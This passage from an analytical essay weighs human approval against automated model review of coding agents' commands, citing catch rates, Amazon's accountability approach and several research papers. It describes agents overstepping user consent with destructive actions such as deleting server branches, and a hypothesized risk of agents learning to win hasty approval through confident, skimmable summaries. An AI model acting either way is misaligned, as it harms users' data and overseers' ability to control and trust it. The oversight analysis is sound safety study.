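The testers' low catch rate explains most of this disappointing result, but their misses were also related to the reviewer's. The testers denied 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5.2% (six of 116) of those it missed. If the errors had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. Perhaps some commands looked less dangerous to both the testers and the reviewer.

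At these rates, a developer who answered all 200 prompts a day, on top of the automated review, would stop one extra dangerous action about every 88 working days. Stopping each one would take about 17,500 prompts, or nearly $6,000 of the developer's time at the earlier figure of $0.33 per prompt, not counting wrongful denials. The developer's review would be worthwhile only if the average dangerous action did more damage than that.

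This may not hold for errors that depend on what only the user knows. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so a model could recognize most of them from the text without information about the tester's intent. In the branch deletion, the reviewer has to infer whether "old branches" included the server's copies, which the developer already knows. When the reviewer misses real overreach, it typically recognizes the danger but misjudges whether the user consented, and the user could correct that error.

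Suppose the reviewer misses 17% of overreach and the user catches 60% of those misses, about the rate for people in Yan's study who approved each action. About 7% of overreach then gets through, ten percentage points less than with the reviewer alone. If the user catches only 5% of the misses, as in Anthropic's experiment, the reduction is less than one point. To tell which case is more realistic, we would need counts of the overreach caught by both, by only the reviewer, by only the user, and by neither, and nobody has published them.

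The 52 real cases offer a hint, because Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterward. People therefore stopped at least some of these actions, but Anthropic doesn't report how many, or whether they included the nine that the reviewer missed. This selection method also makes people look better at catching bad actions than they are, because it leaves out any action that an employee wrongly approved and nobody later noticed.

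### The dispute over replacing human approval

Anthropic's main argument for replacing routine approval is that people's attention doesn't last. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, agrees. He says in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* that people repeatedly asked to approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

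Brandwine wants "accountability end to end" instead. Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs show which agent acted and for whom, and whoever deployed the agent is responsible if it causes an outage. Accountability gives people a reason to limit an agent's access before it starts, though it can't restore a deleted database. Amazon also caps each agent's permissions and forbids some destructive actions outright.

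Even so, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers after a series of incidents that internal documents linked to AI-assisted code changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools. The added reviews are consistent with Brandwine's argument about repeated approvals, since a senior engineer who reviews a finished change has a very different job from a developer who answers 200 prompts.

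Wang and colleagues argue that human participation remains indispensable, partly because products have converged on it. They found that as of April 2026, none of the 21 systems they examined relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. That finding was already out of date or soon would be, since Anthropic had described auto mode for Claude Code in March and OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April. Both products are among the 21. Perhaps Wang and colleagues defined the category more narrowly, but automated review is now the default in one of the products they cite, so industry practice no longer supports their case.

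Their argument about missing information is much stronger. If a request is ambiguous and the answer exists only in the user's head, a better model can't find it in the conversation. They cite research in which letting agents ask for clarification improved success on software tasks by up to 74%. They also note that whatever misleads the agent may mislead a model that guards it. In both Claude Code and Codex, the agent and the reviewer come from the same company, so they could well share misunderstandings, much as the three people at Citibank did, even if the agent's explanation is hidden from the reviewer.

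A person can supply the missing information without approving every command. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model could look for ambiguities and ask about them before work starts. Developers already do some of this. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that they revise plans with their agents and steer them away from likely problems before work begins. A developer who says at the start that the agent should delete only local branches gives the automated reviewer a definite rule to enforce.

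Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi are less willing to take people's poor performance as a given. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who mostly watch a machine lose the skills and awareness they need to correct it. They want companies to design the work to counter this, with breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They also recommend separating roles, so that the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from it. A developer answering prompts does benefit, because each approval brings their own task closer to completion.

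The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If a company treats approvals as evidence that its agent did well, training could favor agents that get quick approval from tired people, for example by writing confident summaries that are easy to skim. This risk is plausible, but the paper doesn't demonstrate it. Most of the paper's remedies come from other fields, and nobody has tested them together on people who supervise agents. Some, such as making people decide before they see a recommendation, have had mixed results elsewhere.

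For clearly dangerous commands in routine work, the evidence favors the automated reviewer, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi offer no data to the contrary. But their argument raises a problem for Anthropic's advice. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and wrote in March that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" for such changes. If the automated reviewer handles everything else, people will get less practice for these high-stakes reviews.

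The second review should be independent of the first and shouldn't require long practice at reading an agent's commands. Suppose an agent is about to delete closed customer accounts from a live database. Before seeing the agent's command or explanation, a colleague who didn't set the task could use the company's records to count the accounts that should be deleted. The host application would run the deletion only if that count matched the number of accounts the command would delete.
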